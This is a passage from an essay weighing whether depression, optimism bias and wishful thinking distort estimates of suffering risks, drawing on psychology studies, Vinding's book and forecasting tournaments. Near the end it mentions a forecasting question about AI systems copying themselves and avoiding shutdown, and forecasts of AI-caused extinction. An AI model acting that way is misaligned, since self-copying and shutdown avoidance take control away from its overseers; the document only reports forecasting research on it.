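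All the groups thought they had some control. The depressed participants gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and brooding did not make them more accurate. The study was small, so its results are compatible with anything from depressed people giving slightly higher ratings (−0.19 standard deviations) to their giving much lower ones (0.80). The results were only about 1.3 times as likely if depression mattered as if it didn't, which is almost no evidence either way. When Venkatesh and colleagues left out 19 people who had pressed unusually often or unusually rarely, the difference nearly disappeared.

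*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022, in Collabra: Psychology) reported a larger, preregistered test with 246 online workers and 134 students. (This is Don Moore, not the Moore of the 2012 review.) In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button, then saw either a lightbulb or a black box. The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic* describes the three versions of the task. In two, participants had no control, and the bulb appeared 25% or 75% of the time. In the third, it appeared after 75% of presses and never without one, so participants had a lot of control. The third version helps to separate realism from a habit of giving low ratings.

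Dev and colleagues found no evidence that depressed people were more realistic about their control. They also asked participants to estimate their own scores on an intelligence test, and depression made no difference to overconfidence. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, though anxiety may explain this better than depression does, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*.

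Alloy told a reporter that this was not a direct replication and that the original findings still hold. Her reasons appear in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*:

- The new participants who weren't depressed showed no illusion of control, which she called unusual.
- The team asked about the chance of the light coming on throughout the task, where she and Abramson had waited until the end.
- The team measured depression beforehand instead of on the day, so moods might have changed.
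- The team repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust results.

The most serious problem seems to be that cheerful people didn't overestimate their control. Without that illusion, an experiment can't show that depressed people are less prone to it. The repeated questions may have removed the illusion by making everyone keep track of the odds, but this doesn't explain why the more depressed online workers overestimated their control. Venkatesh and colleagues did find the illusion in both groups, but still could not detect a difference between them.

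Alloy also rejected the popular version of her result, that depressed people are more accurate about the world, as "too broad and general a statement". She said that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions. Someone who cites the 1979 paper to defend research on suffering risks would be making roughly the claim she rejects.

Some later experiments have supported the narrower claim. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with low depression scores rated their control at 14.9 on average when they had none, while people with high scores rated it at 1.2. The difference was only just statistically significant.

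*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the largest review so far, combined 151 samples with 33,043 participants. Overall, depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. They tended to be more accurate in tasks that were analytically complex or were about control or themselves, and less accurate in simple tasks, in tasks about other things and in reading ambiguous social situations. Severe clinical depression also made distortion more likely. Lam's university announced the results in Asia Research News under the heading *a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, which is true for some tasks but not on average.

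Estimates of suffering risks are hard to place in either group of tasks because they are complex, which favours realism, but not about the person making them, which favours distortion. Yeung and colleagues also found distortion more often in studies that didn't acknowledge depressive realism, so researchers' expectations may influence their results.

### Depressed people's forecasts

Studies of prediction are more relevant to suffering risks than experiments on control, in which people judge something that has already happened in front of them. In *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) asked 153 people for the probability that each of 40 events would happen to them in the next 30 days. Afterwards, the participants reported which events had happened.

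People with many symptoms of depression were too pessimistic. People with few symptoms were slightly too optimistic, though this could be due to chance. People with mild symptoms had no consistent bias, but this needn't support even a modest form of depressive realism, because a bias that shifts from optimism to pessimism as symptoms increase has to pass through zero somewhere. People at that point needn't be any better at weighing evidence, and they could be wrong about most individual events if their errors cancelled out. *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms*, a 2007 Ohio State University thesis, again found that bias in such predictions was associated with symptoms of depression.

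*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that Strunk has since worked on. The psychologist Joseph Maffly-Kipp and his colleagues chose 372 adults with either very many or very few symptoms of depression and surveyed them three times at monthly intervals. Participants estimated the probability of 40 events, half of them pleasant, such as receiving a gift, and half unpleasant, such as getting a headache. Someone who gives the 20 pleasant events an average probability of 40% in effect expects eight of them, so if ten happen, she was too pessimistic.

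The very depressed participants underestimated pleasant events, and the least depressed overestimated them. For unpleasant events, the depressed participants' predictions were less accurate, but Dolan doesn't report that they were consistently too high. The participants themselves reported what had happened, so depressed people may have forgotten some good events, which would have made them look less pessimistic than they were.

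If this pattern carried over to the far future, a depressed researcher would underestimate future happiness but wouldn't necessarily overestimate the chance of catastrophic suffering. This would matter most when she compared reducing suffering risks with preventing extinction. Someone who counts a unit of suffering as seven times as important as a unit of happiness will welcome humanity's survival if she expects ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but not if low mood makes her expect only five.

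Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013), in *Depression and forecast accuracy*, studied predictions about the 2010 football World Cup, an event outside the forecasters' own lives. In two rounds of predictions, the more depressed forecasters were less accurate, mainly because they strayed further from base rates (how often events of a given kind happen). With 32 teams, a team picked at random has about a 3% chance of winning. The loss of accuracy was greatest for events with low base rates. A forecast for a 3% event can be too low by at most three percentage points but too high by far more, so large errors about such events are likely to be overestimates.

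This is more worrying for people who study suffering risks, since most of the events they study are also supposed to be unlikely. But the same habit would inflate the chance of an unlikely utopia, so it isn't pessimism. Suffering on an astronomical scale also has no base rate for a forecaster to neglect.

Some evidence suggests that depression can make judgement more accurate. In *The Up Side of Being Down*, Jannati, Khalaf and Nguyen studied Estimize, a website where users predict companies' earnings. The users' forecasts were more accurate when a larger share of the American population was depressed. Most of the improvement was in optimistic forecasts and in forecasts from users who took longer to issue them. The study relates accuracy to depression in the whole population, so it can't show that the depressed users were the ones who improved. Jannati and colleagues also limit their claim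 to depression that isn't severe.

These results may be compatible, because low mood improves a forecast that would have been too hopeful and worsens one that would have been about right. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 5%, and low mood doubles people's estimates. Someone who would have said 2% now says 4%, which is closer to the truth, while someone who would have said 5% now says 10%, which is further from it. Whether depression would help or harm forecasts of suffering risks therefore depends on how accurate people are about the far future when they are well.

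### From next month to the next thousand years

The judgements tested in these studies are very different from estimates about civilisation centuries ahead. Someone predicting her next month has lived through many similar months, and she can partly make her predictions come true. If she expects a miserable weekend, she may turn down an invitation and so make the weekend miserable. A researcher estimating the chance that a future civilisation will create vast numbers of suffering minds has no earlier cases to go on. She relies on arguments about technology and conflict, which her colleagues can criticise and she can revise over several years and in different moods.

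Without feedback, she may never discover that she is too gloomy, so not all of these differences protect her. But they do mean that nobody can use the size of a bias found in a study of headaches and gifts to correct her estimate.

The average effects are also small. In the earlier model of how people's estimates vary, one standard deviation was one unit of log-odds. If depression shifted estimates upwards by the 0.09 standard deviations that Yeung and colleagues found, a 5% forecast would become about 5.4%. The actual shift may not be exactly that size, and severe depression might cause a larger one, but a critic would need evidence of a much bigger distortion to dismiss the 5% altogether.

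### Knowing how bad suffering is

A person can be a poor judge of how likely something is and still know what it is like. Someone who has had excruciating headaches may not know how common they are, but she knows how they feel, which most doctors don't. In the formula, this knowledge bears on the amount of suffering an event would involve, and perhaps on the moral weight, but not on the probability. A researcher's past severe depression could therefore be a reason to trust her more about how bad suffering can get, even if it were also a reason to trust her less about how likely it is.

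The argument for giving a depressed person's judgement extra weight relies on what psychologists call the empathy gap, the tendency to misjudge states unlike our current one. Someone who has just eaten may struggle to imagine how hungry she will be tomorrow. Similarly, people who feel well may be unable to imagine agony, and may give it too little weight when they think about the future. If so, people who have suffered severely know something about how bad agony is that most people who set priorities do not.

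A commenter on *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, an online post about how to weigh the best futures against the worst, makes this case. The commenter compares someone who has never suffered severely to someone who has never smelled anything worse than a fart, and so has no idea how long they could stand a small room full of rotting animals and ammonia. The commenter says that suffering can keep getting worse far beyond the point where a person wants only to stop existing, and that they would turn down 300 years of wonderful life if it came with another ten years of severe depression without pleasure.

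Another commenter would probably accept a year in the worst possible hell for a year in the greatest possible heaven. The first commenter thinks the gap between the very worst lives and those at the fifth percentile of happiness is larger than the gap between the fifth percentile and the top, while the second guesses that differences matter most around the middle and less towards both ends. The second commenter admits to having suffered little, but says that everyone's range of experience is limited and impossible to communicate, so nobody's judgement should settle the question for everyone else.

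This reply seems hasty. Experience is hard to communicate, but someone who has had an experience still knows more about it than someone who hasn't. People also seem to answer questions about extreme suffering without really imagining it. In a survey of a blog's readers mentioned in the same discussion, 6% said they would prefer certain hell to not existing. Some were presumably joking or careless, but it is hard to believe that the rest had a clear idea of hell.

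People tend to overestimate how bad an event will make them feel, so research on how well people predict their feelings supports the argument less than one might expect. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* gives the example of athletes who felt less bad after losing than they had predicted. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked people to predict how satisfied they would be after an event in their own lives. Of the factors they tested, only whether the event was good or bad explained how far off the predictions were. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, people made only small errors when predicting their feelings about ordinary days and minor unpleasant events.

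But an athlete who overestimates her disappointment has lost before, so she knows the feeling and misjudges only how much of it she will feel. A person who has never been in agony may not know what she is trying to predict. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* suggests using people's predictions of their own happiness to test how well they imagine new experiences such as becoming a parent. No ethical experiment could do the same for torture, so the empathy gap for the worst suffering, though plausible, is largely untested.

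Even if the gap is large, the argument shows only that severe suffering is worse than most people think. To conclude that no amount of happiness could make up for it, we would also need to know how good happiness can be.

### The same gap in the other direction

The critic replies that a depressed person may be as bad at imagining happiness as a happy person is at imagining agony. If the empathy gap discredits a happy person's view of suffering, it should also discredit a depressed person's view of happiness.

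Some direct evidence supports this. *Affective forecasting dynamics as an early intervention target in depression* tracked people's expected and actual feelings in daily life. The expectations of people with symptoms of depression predicted their later feelings less accurately, and depended more on how they had been feeling before. The Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception* describes work by the psychologist Tobias Kube and his colleagues on how depressed people can disregard good experiences that conflict with their expectations. Maffly-Kipp's depressed participants did something similar. After a pleasant event, they readily raised their expectations for the next month, but tended to lower them again by the month after. They were much less likely to reverse their conclusions about unpleasant events.

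So a person who is currently depressed may have had many good experiences and still give them too little weight. Someone who has recovered has known both states and is probably a better judge than either a depressed person or someone who has never suffered much. But she has to compare a memory of despair with her present mood, and the empathy gap may now lead her to underrate the despair.

Researchers could measure how far mood affects these judgements by asking patients the same question before, during and after treatment. They could use Caviola and colleagues' question about what share of a world's people must be happy. If patients typically answered 90% when they were ill and 75% once they had recovered, the moral weight they gave suffering would have fallen from 9 to 3, and critics would have good evidence that depression can raise it. They would still need a reason to think the later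 answer was correct.

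## Does optimism bias distort the other side's judgement more?

It may, but most of the evidence for optimism bias concerns people's expectations about their own lives, and psychologists disagree about how much of the bias is real. Vinding appeals to it when he considers whether a focus on suffering comes from pessimism. He accepts that some people expect too much misfortune, but thinks many more expect too little, so most of us should worry more about being too optimistic. If he is right, critics who suspect worried researchers of bias have at least as much reason to suspect their own judgement.

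### How psychologists measure optimism

In the oldest method, people compare themselves with their peers. The psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students whether various events were more or less likely to happen to them than to their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad ones less likely. Psychologists took this as a sign of bias because it seems impossible for most people to be safer than average.

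Another method compares a person's estimate with an outside standard, such as how often the event happens to people in general. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* cites a definition of unrealistic optimism as the gap between them when the estimate is more favourable. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot, whom Vinding quotes, says that people underestimate their chances of divorce, car accidents and cancer, and overestimate their job prospects and their children's talents. She calls optimism bias "one of the most consistent, prevalent, and robust biases" that researchers have documented. But it is difficult to choose the right standard for each person, since a non-smoker, for example, is being realistic if she puts her risk of lung cancer below the national average.

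Sharot's best-known experiments use a third method, which measures how people respond to news:

1. A participant estimates the chance that something will happen to her, such as card fraud.
2. The researchers tell her how often it happens to people in general.
3. She estimates her own chance again.
4. The researchers compare how far people move after good news and after bad news.

Sharot and her colleagues found that people revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad news. Suppose two people learn that the average risk of some misfortune is 30%. The one who had put their own risk at 40% might lower it to 32%, while the one who had put it at 20% might raise it only to 23%. If people did this all their lives, they could stay too hopeful however much evidence they saw. *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shah, 2012) describes a later experiment in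 which Sharot's team gave people a drug that boosts dopamine. The drug made them more optimistic, apparently by weakening their response to bad news.

### Is the bias a statistical artefact?

Most people can be safer than average. The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that the usual way of comparing people with their peers can therefore make a group look optimistic when nobody in it is. Suppose 5% of people will get a certain disease, and everyone knows whether they will get it. Researchers ask each person to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). 95% of people correctly answer −3 and 5% correctly answer +3. The average answer is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism.

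This happens because the scale has no answer extreme enough for the five to balance the 95. Real people know much less about their futures, but partial knowledge can have a similar effect. If the rare event is good, such as winning a prize, the same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic, so a fair test has to include both good and bad rare events.

In 2012 Punit Shah described optimism bias as a pervasive feature of human judgement, but he later joined Harris, Hahn and others in criticising the experiments on news. One problem is that the experiments can record good news as bad. A woman might think that the average risk of a disease is 30% and that hers is 15%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 25%. Since this is higher than 15%, the researchers record it as bad news and expect her estimate to rise. But the average is lower than she had thought,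 so she sensibly cuts her estimate to 12.5%. In the data, she appears to have become more hopeful after bad news.

Sharot and her colleague Neil Garrett had already addressed part of this problem in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014). They tried different definitions of good news and still found lopsided updating when people judged their own risks. After Shah and his colleagues published their criticism in 2016, Garrett and Sharot reported three further tests in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) and argued that the critics' methods were flawed. They found the bias for both good and bad events, and that people came closer to the ideal response after good news than after bad.

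The critics then tested neutral events, for which neither a higher nor a lower chance is good news. In 2022 they reported that people's updating was lopsided even for these events, which optimism couldn't explain. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt to replicate that result. In 2024, economists reviewing the research for their own study still described an active debate about whether wishful thinking exists and how far it extends.

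The debate is unresolved, but the peer comparisons look like the weakest evidence, since they can show a bias where there is none. Vinding's claim that optimism is much stronger and more common than pessimism may be true, but the research behind it is more disputed than his chapter suggests.

Even if lopsided updating is real, it may have little to do with temperament. *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs* reports three experiments in which a generally optimistic outlook did not predict how people changed their beliefs about themselves. Other studies that treated optimism as a matter of degree had the same result. Sharot's team did find a link, but only by dividing people into high and low optimists. So it would be rash to attribute either hopeful or worried forecasts to the forecaster's temperament.

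### Wishful thinking under threat

The economists' own experiments avoid most of these problems. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, gave people a reason to hope that something was false, and then checked how well they could see that it was true. The study appeared in the American Economic Review and had 1,714 participants in five experiments. The first took place in a laboratory in Amsterdam:

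1. The researchers attached a device to the participant's wrist that could deliver a mild electric shock.
2. A striped pattern, tilted to the left or the right, flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds.
3. The participant said which way it tilted, and could win money for being right.
4. If it tilted in the direction linked to shocks, she had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, whatever she had answered.

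Her answer couldn't prevent the shock, so a wrong one could gain her only a few calmer seconds. Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns and 68.6% of the threatening ones. In three online experiments, Engelmann and colleagues replaced the shock with a loss of money, and the gap in accuracy ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points. Across all four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced their accuracy above chance by nearly a third.

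People fooled themselves more when the patterns were hard to tell apart. Paying them more for correct answers (£10 instead of 5 pence in one experiment) usually made no difference. It helped only in a task that involved judging whether more of 100 dots were red or blue, and only among people who sometimes counted the dots. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking.

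The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half of its 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8. Those facing losses were about 14 points worse at seeing the unwelcome pattern. Those hoping for gains were about 5 points better at seeing theirs, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that anxiety probably drives the effect. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* describes almost the reverse. Its optimistic participants overestimated their chance of a reward but did not underestimate their chance of a loss. The studies don't strictly conflict, because they used different tasks and the second compared people with different outlooks, but it is too early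 to say that hope distorts judgement only about bad outcomes.

Suffering risks have two of the features that encouraged wishful thinking in these experiments. They are very bad, and the evidence about them is ambiguous. But the participants were also about to be hurt themselves, whereas few people feel afraid when they think about suffering in another galaxy in ten thousand years. Joël van der Weele, one of the researchers, told the University of Amsterdam that people also become too hopeful about climate change, which is a closer comparison. But in a 2022 draft of the paper, Engelmann and colleagues reported no correlation between participants' wishful thinking and how much they worried about climate change.

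The effect on stated beliefs was also small, at least in the first experiment. Half the patterns there were threatening, and participants on average put the probability that they had seen a threatening one at 48.6%. An equal shift in log-odds would turn a 5% forecast of a suffering risk into 4.7%. A similar calculation for depression raised 5% to about 5.4%. The money experiments produced more wishful thinking than the shocks did, and neither calculation can measure the true size of the error for events so remote. But laboratory results like these can't explain why one person puts a risk at 10% and another at 0.1%.

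People also differed in how much wishful thinking they showed. In a 2019 draft that covered only the first experiment, Engelmann and colleagues reported that about 63% of the 60 participants showed some, while the rest showed none or the opposite tendency. The later experiments had enough trials to show that each person's tendency was fairly stable.

People who reported more anxiety about losing money tended to show more wishful thinking. The link was weak, but if it is real, anxious people may be more likely than calm people to mistake a threat for something harmless. This result is awkward for critics who attribute concern about suffering risks to temperament and say that anxious people see danger everywhere.

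But the participants could do nothing about the threat, which might be why they looked for comfort. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether people would be more realistic if they could pay to avert the bad outcome. If so, people who think they can reduce suffering risks may have less need to deny them than people who feel helpless.

### Vinding's list of biases

Vinding's book has a 30-page chapter on biases that lead people to give suffering too little weight. One of his most persuasive examples is avoidance. Thinking about extreme suffering is painful, so we avoid it, and then confidently deny that such suffering could matter more than anything else. Vinding cites the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who argued that denial of atrocities is normal and awareness of them rare. He also cites research in which people made more sympathetic moral judgements after watching someone in pain or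 feeling pain themselves.

He also mentions a 1966 experiment in which people watched an actor who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. When they couldn't intervene, they tended to think less of the victim. The researchers suggested that this protected the participants' belief in a just world. Most people presumably feel just as helpless about suffering in the far future, but its victims are so hard to picture that people may not think less of them.

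People may avoid thinking about extreme suffering because it is painful, and there is no obvious equivalent for bliss. But someone who avoids a subject usually forms no opinion about it, rather than a low estimate of the risk. Avoidance may explain why so few people have considered suffering risks, but not why some have considered them at length and remain unconvinced. Looking closely at suffering doesn't always improve judgement either. A juror who has just seen photographs of a murder victim understands the crime better, but may also be too ready to convict the defendant.

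Vinding also argues that we misremember our own lives. People rate their well-being higher in retrospect than when they report it day by day. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that memory can lead people to prefer more pain to less. After holding a hand in painfully cold water for a shorter and a longer period, most participants chose to repeat the longer one because it ended with slightly warmer water.

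In a pilot study, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had students' phones vibrate at random times and asked whether they would want to relive the moment just before. On average, they said that 72% of the moments were not worth reliving. Metzinger suggests that we evolved to overlook this so that we keep striving. He admits that the result "cannot count as significant" and calls his hypothesis speculative.

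Even a large study with the same result would be hard to interpret. You might not want to relive brushing your teeth or waiting for a bus, but that doesn't mean you were suffering. The question also leaves out the value a moment has because of what it leads to, such as an hour of revision before an exam. And people who remember their lives as better than they were may still have had good lives.

Metzinger also claims that our deepest bias is an "existence bias", which makes us do almost anything to go on living. Vinding adds that it might make us favour the survival of our species and its spread into space, however much suffering that causes. Metzinger's claim is plausible, since animals that didn't cling to life left fewer descendants. But a desire to live isn't a false belief, and many people who fear their own death care little about what happens in a million years. If the bias extended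 easily from our own lives to our species, we would expect far more people to work on preventing human extinction. Vinding's suggestion is also similar to the evolutionary argument against optimism, and needs the same kind of evidence.

One reader who reviewed the first part of the book found it heavily biased. He felt that Vinding was trying to persuade rather than explain, that many of the biases he described were unconvincing, and that some could apply just as well in the other direction. He also complained that Vinding didn't discuss biases in favour of a focus on suffering nearly as much.

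The last complaint is partly unfair, because the chapter ends with a section on that subject. The section covers confirmation bias and conformity among people who already agree, as well as negativity bias, pessimism bias, depression and the fear of losses. But it takes up fewer than four of the chapter's 30 pages, and Vinding concludes that these biases are "comparatively few and weak".

The reviewer is right that several items on the list apply to happiness as well as suffering. Vinding says that we can't grasp large numbers of victims, that routine suffering never makes the news, and that future suffering is too abstract to move us, but the same is true of large numbers of happy people, routine contentment and future joy. These biases could make people neglect the far future altogether, but they give no reason to think that people underestimate its suffering more than its happiness. Without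 them, the argument rests mostly on avoidance, rosy memory and wishful thinking.

### Could anyone want suffering to matter most?

Vinding argues that wishful thinking can't easily favour a focus on suffering because the conclusion is unwelcome. He reports that he resisted it for a long time and that part of his mind still does.

But a belief can be unwelcome in itself and still be rewarding to hold. Nobody wants a secret conspiracy to run the world, but some people enjoy thinking they are among the few who have noticed one. Cohen's claim that awareness of everyday horrors is rare could have the same appeal, since anyone who accepts it can count herself among the clear-sighted. Someone who thinks that suffering matters most may also feel more serious and compassionate than people with other priorities. And if astronomical suffering is possible and almost nobody is trying to prevent it, the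 few who are may be doing some of the most important work in history, which is a flattering thing for them to believe.

Vinding is open to explanations of this kind for the other side's views. He argues that people like to present themselves and the world in a positive light, which discourages them from endorsing a bleak view. In a footnote, he speculates that some people may want a huge future population partly because its members would admire them for bringing it about. If wanting future people's admiration can make someone more optimistic, wanting to be remembered for preventing a catastrophe could make someone more concerned about suffering risks.

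As with the rewards for gloom discussed earlier, the social drawbacks probably outweigh such rewards for most people, but perhaps not for those already in a group that values these ideas.

Pessimism can also comfort people more directly. Some people expect the worst in order to avoid disappointment, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. In the experiments on shocks and losses, people who described themselves as defensive pessimists tended to show less wishful thinking, though the link was clear only among participants who found the instructions easy to follow. This motive probably has little effect on forecasts of the far future, because nobody alive today will be there to feel disappointed or relieved.

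So Vinding's claim is too broad. People rarely want terrible things to be true, which gives hopeful beliefs an advantage. But people also want to be perceptive, good and important, and believing that something terrible is true can help them feel that they are.

### From one's own life to humanity's future

A person can be too optimistic about her marriage and too pessimistic about the world. Most people are too pessimistic about trends in poverty and kindness, so humans can't be optimists about everything. Garrett and Sharot's 2014 study suggests a similar difference. Participants appeared to respond more to good news when estimating both their own risks and the population's, but their earlier beliefs could explain the pattern for the population. Once those beliefs were taken into account, only their estimates of their own risks still showed a bias.

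Optimism sometimes extends to groups people identify with. Football fans overestimate their team's chances, and in one study they did so even when they could earn up to $50 for accurate predictions. People who think of humanity as their team, and of its spread through space as winning, might overestimate its prospects too. They might be especially likely to overlook suffering risks, whose victims could be animals or computer programs that few people would count as part of the team.

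Vinding offers a different reason to expect people to be optimistic about the distant future. Many cultures have independently come to believe in something that will eventually make all the suffering worthwhile, such as heaven, spiritual bliss or a coming utopia. He takes this as a sign that such beliefs come naturally to people and that we should be wary of forecasts that resemble them. But many cultures have also believed in hells and in the end of the world. These stories often end happily for believers, so they don't refute him, but they show that people can easily imagine vast future suffering when their tradition describes it.

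### Are effective altruists too hopeful?

Some people in effective altruism think that the movement leans towards optimism. One researcher argues that preventing human extinction deserves top priority only if the future is likely to be very good, and that most people who give it that priority have never examined this assumption. The researcher had raised it with many people who prioritise the far future, and guessed that more than 90% of them had never considered it. The researcher suggests that people dread the thought that humanity's legacy could be a tragedy and prefer to see themselves as saving the world. More than a decade of work on extinction has also given the movement's members and institutions a stake in believing that the future will be good.

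Others had a different impression. One commenter estimated that about 70% of the AI risk researchers they had talked to were at least somewhat familiar with the idea that the future might not be good. Another said that "maybe it's okay if everyone dies" was a common first response to hearing about extinction risks. All these impressions come from personal conversations, and the original researcher warned that the sample was not representative. Never having considered a question is also different from being biased about it, though it does leave a person with little basis for confidence in their answer.

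The same researcher listed arguments for and against expecting a good future and scored each one. About three in ten methods of combining the scores give a strongly negative total, four give a slightly negative one, three give a slightly positive one, and hardly any give a strongly positive one. The scores are one person's judgement calls, and the researcher advises readers not to rely on them much. Still, they show that someone can work through the arguments in detail without reaching the optimism that many colleagues take for granted. The researcher also accepts that people could be biased towards pessimism in social circles where predicting doom is fashionable.

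A second critic noticed another kind of optimism. After an unsuccessful work trial at a prominent organisation in the movement, he learned that someone there had called him a bit of a downer, though his colleagues elsewhere find him unusually positive. He attributes this to the movement selecting ambitious people and encouraging them to treat every problem as solvable. He says this attitude is useful for starting a difficult project but bad for deciding which project to fund. He donates to malaria prevention because he thought the chance of finding and carrying out a solution to the risk of an AI catastrophe was too low.

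One person replied that effective altruists are also unusually pessimistic about some things, which is hard to deny, since their work includes discussing human extinction. The same person thought the critic's numbers were far too low, and put the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe at closer to one in ten. They disagreed about whether anyone can reduce the danger, not about whether the future will be good if humanity survives.

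These two kinds of optimism have opposite effects on concern about suffering risks. Someone who assumes the future will be good will probably underestimate the chance of astronomical suffering. Someone who assumes every problem has a solution will overestimate their chance of preventing it, and so give that work too high a priority. If effective altruists lean towards both, their optimism could make them neglect suffering risks or take them too seriously, depending on which error is larger.

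## Could forecasting records settle who is biased?

Forecasting records could show whether gloomy people exaggerate ordinary dangers, but not whose estimate of astronomical suffering is right. Researchers find errors in forecasts by comparing them with what happened. They may never be able to do this for suffering risks, so they would have to use the same people's forecasts of nearer and more common events.

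### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities someone gave to events and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist each consider 40 harms that might occur next year, such as an epidemic in one country or a bank failure in another. The pessimist gives each harm a 30% chance and the optimist gives each 10%. Six of the harms occur.

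- Pessimist: (6 × 0.7² + 34 × 0.3²) ÷ 40 = 0.150
- Optimist: (6 × 0.9² + 34 × 0.1²) ÷ 40 = 0.130

The optimist did better, but neither forecaster was right, because 15% of the harms occurred. Someone who said 15% every time would have scored 0.1275, only slightly better than the optimist.

Luck could easily explain the optimist's error but not the pessimist's. If every harm had a 30% chance, six or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. If every harm had a 10% chance, six or more would occur about 21% of the time. Forty questions are enough to count against the pessimist, but too few to distinguish 10% from 15% reliably. That would take more than 300 questions, and distinguishing Ana's 5% from Ben's 10% in the earlier example would take about 200. These figures all assume that the harms are independent. If one war could cause ten of them, the 40 questions would provide much less information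 than 40 independent ones.

A good Brier score also doesn't rule out bias. A third forecaster might give 60% to ten of the harms, five of which occur, and 13% to the other thirty, one of which occurs. Her forecasts would average about 25%, ten percentage points too high, yet she would score 0.096, far better than the optimist, because she can tell which harms are more likely. To detect pessimism, researchers have to check her calibration, specifically whether her forecasts are too high on average.

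### What the existential risk tournament found

Much of what psychologists know about forecasting skill comes from tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers score the answers. The research wing of the US intelligence community sponsored four large tournaments between 2011 and 2015, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy over short periods, usually up to two years.

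In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and experts together for a tournament about threats to humanity. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds, mostly without success. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons.

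We would expect that last result if some people were simply gloomier than others, but also if they disagreed about how well societies cope with disasters or used small numbers differently. Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An institute employee, giving a personal view, expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities.

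The tournament also included short-term questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the people who feared extinction were worse forecasters. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers. On those 38, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, and experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

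Their mistakes don't suggest general gloom either. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. However, these experts were presumably climate specialists rather than the AI specialists whose fears stood out.

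Thirty-eight questions are also too few to reveal a modest bias. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which helps explain why individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

Critics can make more use of a result from Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* reported that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues think people may look for evidence that confirms their views once there is little chance of anyone proving them wrong. If so, a bias could be strongest in forecasts too distant for a track record to test. But the same pattern would appear if someone thought, for good reasons, that the danger would come from AI systems nobody had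 built yet. This kind of bias also isn't specific to pessimists, since hopeful people can look for confirmation too.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied why people disagree so much about AI. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and debating. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

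The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. So people who forecast the next few years equally well may still disagree about the rest of the century.

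The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. Very low well-being is the nearest that either study came to suffering risks, but it falls far short of astronomical suffering, and the combined figures don't show how likely either group thought it was. Even the sceptics' forecast was hardly optimistic. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about timing, and about whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

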